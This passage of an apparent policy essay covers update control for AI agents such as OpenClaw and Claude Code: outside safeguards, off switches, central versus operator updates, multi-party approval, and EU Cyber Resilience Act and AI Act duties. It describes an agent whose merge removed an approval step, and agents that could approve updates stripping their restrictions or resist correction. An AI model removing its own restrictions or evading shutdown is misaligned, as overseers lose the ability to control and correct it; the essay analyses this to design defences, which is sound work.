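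The installation's version number is now up to date, so a scanner that checks only version numbers would wrongly report that it has the protection.

The agent was writing code for the next version of a system that people need to control, and that code gives them less control. This may have been an honest mistake, but an agent that wanted to avoid approvals could leave the same evidence, so the safeguards shouldn't depend on working out the agent's motives.

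### Safeguards outside the agent

Restrictions can be tested separately. A useful test would ask the new version to delete a dummy file, refuse approval, and check that the file still exists. Because the test checks the effect, not the code, it works however the user has rewritten the function.

An operator's existing tests can't cover a restriction that upstream has just added, so upstream should publish a test with each new restriction. The updater should take that test directly from the upstream release. If the test came from the merged copy, the agent could change it or lose it in the same merge conflict that loses the restriction.

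Moving the approval step out of the code that users customise would be safer still. The agent's account would have no permission to delete files, and a small separate program would delete them once the owner agreed. Then a bad merge in the agent's code couldn't remove the step. This takes more work to build, and users who customise the small program would again risk losing the step in a bad merge.

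An agent can propose a version and resolve merge conflicts, but a different account should control the update channel, the upstream address, the version limits and the approval key. Otherwise, if an update removes one of the agent's restrictions, the agent can approve that update or block a later one that restores the restriction.

Since the publisher's signature doesn't cover a merged copy, the operator should sign the exact merged code after the tests and review, and the program that starts the agent should refuse to run anything else. That program and the public key it uses to check the signature must be stored where the agent can't modify them.

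People must be able to stop the agent even if its updater is broken or malicious. Turning off the agent may not be enough. According to OpenClaw, shutting down its central service cancels the search for updates but doesn't stop an update already handed to the separate updater. That updater normally restarts the service, so a person could stop the agent and then find a new version running.

A reliable off switch would act from outside the agent, through the operating system or the cloud account. It would stop both the agent and the updater, prevent them from restarting, and suspend the agent's credentials. The operator should test it on a working installation before an emergency, to check that no background service restarts the agent.

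Soares and colleagues would object that these measures only restrain the agent. They think it's unwise to build a system that wants to resist correction and then rely on barriers, because a smarter system might find a way around them. They would rather design one that has no incentive to resist. This objection gets stronger as models get better at breaking into computers. But the two approaches can be used together, and an outside check can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a lost approval step, even in an agent with no wish to resist.

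### Central control or operator control

There is a good case for letting developers force updates. Many operators forget to install fixes, and some never learn that a fix exists. Their unpatched machines can harm others, as when a worm steals credentials and infects more packages. A developer who can update every installation within a day fixes vulnerabilities much faster than thousands of operators acting separately.

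Operators have good reasons to object to forced updates, which could remove a feature, collect more data or loosen a permission. Someone could pressure the developer into adding a backdoor. And if the developer makes a mistake or loses control of the channel, a bad version reaches everyone.

Suppose 100,000 installations receive ten security fixes a year. Under central control, every fix arrives one day after publication. Under operator control, installations take ten days on average. Once every 50 years an attacker publishes a malicious release that stays up for a day. It reaches all installations under central control, but only about 10% under operator control. The average number of compromised installations a year would be:

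| Who controls updates | 0.01% daily chance of exploiting each hole | 0.1% daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Operators | 1,200 | 10,200 |

In this example, central control causes less harm if the daily chance of exploitation is above about 0.02%. The case for central control would be stronger if AI helped attackers turn published fixes into exploits faster, but weaker if it helped them take over update channels.

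Under operator control the harm is spread out, but under central control most of it can come in one day that affects all 100,000 installations. That is worse than the average suggests, because everyone would need help at once and people would have few clean machines to work from. For agents that run hospitals or payment systems, it may be worth accepting more small incidents to avoid one large one.

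A reasonable compromise is to install narrow security fixes automatically, while letting operators opt out, and to require the operator's consent for new features and looser permissions. This works only if developers publish the two separately, since otherwise an operator has to accept the new features or permissions to get the fix. Organisations already have some of this control. For example, they can limit which versions of Claude Code they run.

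### Approval by several parties

Another compromise is to require several parties to approve an update. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose this in *Part II* for hardware that would check how companies use AI chips, for example under an international agreement. The hardware would accept new checking software only if enough members of a group chosen in advance approved it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers.

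The group that approves an agent's updates might be the developer, the operator and an independent reviewer. If an update needs approval from any *k* of *n* parties, then *k* of them can push through a bad update, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a fix by refusing or not answering. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* to make bad updates harder to approve also makes fixes easier to block.

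Suppose each of three parties has an 80% chance of answering an urgent request within an hour, independently of the others, and all of them want the fix:

| Rule | Parties needed to push through a bad update | Parties needed to block a fix | Chance of approving the fix within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 51% |

Requiring approval from two of the three parties looks best for ordinary updates. As with key thresholds, this gives less protection if the parties share a weakness, for example if the reviewer depends on the developer for income.

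An update can also change the rules for later updates, which is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne mention this possibility in their design goals. Under a two-of-three rule, the developer and the reviewer could approve an update that removes the operator from the group. They could then change the rule so that the developer decides alone, and every step would follow the rules in force at the time.

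A higher approval threshold for rule changes can be bypassed if security fixes are able to edit the program that counts approvals. Suppose a fix needs approval from two of five parties and a rule change needs four. Two parties could approve a "fix" that removes the count, and two approvals would then be enough for any update, whatever the written rules require. The system should therefore classify each update by what it can change, regardless of its label, and prevent ordinary fixes from editing the approval program.

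TUF accepts a change of root keys only if enough holders of both the old and the new keys sign it. This stops outsiders from replacing the keys, but the existing majority can still remove a minority. Making the rules permanent would protect the minority, but then nobody could fix a bug in the approval program or replace a party that had disappeared.

A high approval threshold combined with a long public delay seems the most sensible choice for rule changes. The delay would give an outvoted operator time to object, move to another agent or keep the old version. Whatever the group decides about updates, the operator should be able to stop the agent without anyone else's approval, because an unnecessary shutdown usually does much less harm than a bad update.

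### Hosted models and open copies

Who can withdraw a model depends mostly on where it runs. A provider can replace or withdraw a hosted model for every customer at once, and customers can't refuse. This is useful if the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also lets a provider break a working agent.

Nobody can recall open model weights or source code once people have copied them. A developer can publish a fix, but it reaches only those who install it, and anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep the old copy indefinitely. This protects operators if a provider goes out of business or abuses its position, but it also removes one way for others to withdraw a dangerous system.

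Many agents combine a program that the operator runs with a model that a provider hosts. If an operator runs OpenClaw with a hosted model, the model's provider can cut off access, but the operator may be able to switch to another provider or to an open model. Claude Code is easier to withdraw because Anthropic requires an account to use it, even when the program is on the user's machine. In either case, withdrawal stops the agent but doesn't repair it or remove any scheduled jobs or stolen credentials that don't depend on the model.

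Hardware could make it possible to withdraw some open models. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would make AI chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Unlike with an ordinary update channel, a lost connection would eventually stop the system. This would help stop a model that nobody could otherwise recall, but if the authorisation service failed or was taken over, every chip that depended on it could shut down. The firmware wouldn't affect models running on older or unmodified chips.

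### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act comes close to the compromise of automatic fixes that operators can decline. Its requirements for manufacturers include the following:

- Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, within "an appropriate timeframe".
- Users must get notice of available updates, a clear and easy way to opt out, and an option to postpone updates temporarily.
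- Where technically feasible, security updates must be separate from updates that change features.
- Manufacturers must provide security updates without delay and generally free of charge.

User instructions must also explain how to turn off automatic installation. The Act doesn't set a minimum length for postponement, so it's unclear whether a single one-hour hold like OpenClaw's would be enough.

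Separating security fixes from features may matter most for agents. Claude Code's background updates can change what the agent may do without asking, and separate security fixes would let users stay safe without accepting such changes. But the Act requires this separation only "where technically feasible", which gives developers a lot of discretion. The Act also requires products to protect programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised. This could plausibly cover an agent that rewrites its own update settings, though nobody seems to have tested this interpretation.

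The rule on automatic updates doesn't cover products mainly intended as components of other products, or products for which users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those for professional networks. An agent on a company's servers might be exempt for the second reason. Its manufacturer would still have to tell users about vulnerabilities and provide fixes without delay.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's non-binding July guidance, says the Act covers software that people download or install, but generally not software they only use remotely. Remote processing does count if the manufacturer developed it and the product needs it to work. Claude Code's hosted model would therefore probably count as part of the product, while a model that OpenClaw gets from another company probably wouldn't.

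The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. Supplying a free program can still be commercial, for instance if the developer uses it to sell other services. Individuals who publish a free agent without making money from it are outside the Act. Organisations that support free software for commercial use have lighter duties and are exempt from the Act's fines. Manufacturers that break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Free open-source agents, which are the hardest to withdraw, are therefore also the least likely to have a manufacturer with full legal duties.

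According to Orrick, someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A company that sold the customised agent, which had lost its approval step, might therefore be responsible for the change, even though a coding agent made it.

The Act already requires manufacturers to report severe incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of one and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The Act gives malicious code in a manufacturer's security update channel as an example of a severe incident. The malicious `agent-framework` releases came two months after this duty began and look like a similar case, but whether Microsoft had to report them depends on whether the free toolkit counts as a product on the market.

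Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For an agent, reaching a safe state could mean cancelling a half-finished payment before stopping.

The provider, meaning the developer, has to build these measures into the system or specify measures for the operator to put in place. Article 14 doesn't mention updates or require the stop button to be independent of the updater. It applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes a general coding agent but could include an agent that sorts job applications.

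| Rule | Starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting, including for older products | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: automatic updates and most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act dates because technical standards weren't ready and countries had been slow to set up authorities.

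Apart from reporting, both laws mostly exempt products that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. (High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The exemption gives developers a reason to leave old designs alone. An ordinary security fix probably wouldn't end it, but a redesign that gave an old agent a better updater or stronger approval rules might. The Commission's guidance reduces this problem for the Cyber Resilience Act, because a substantial change to an older product doesn't bring the whole product under the new rules.
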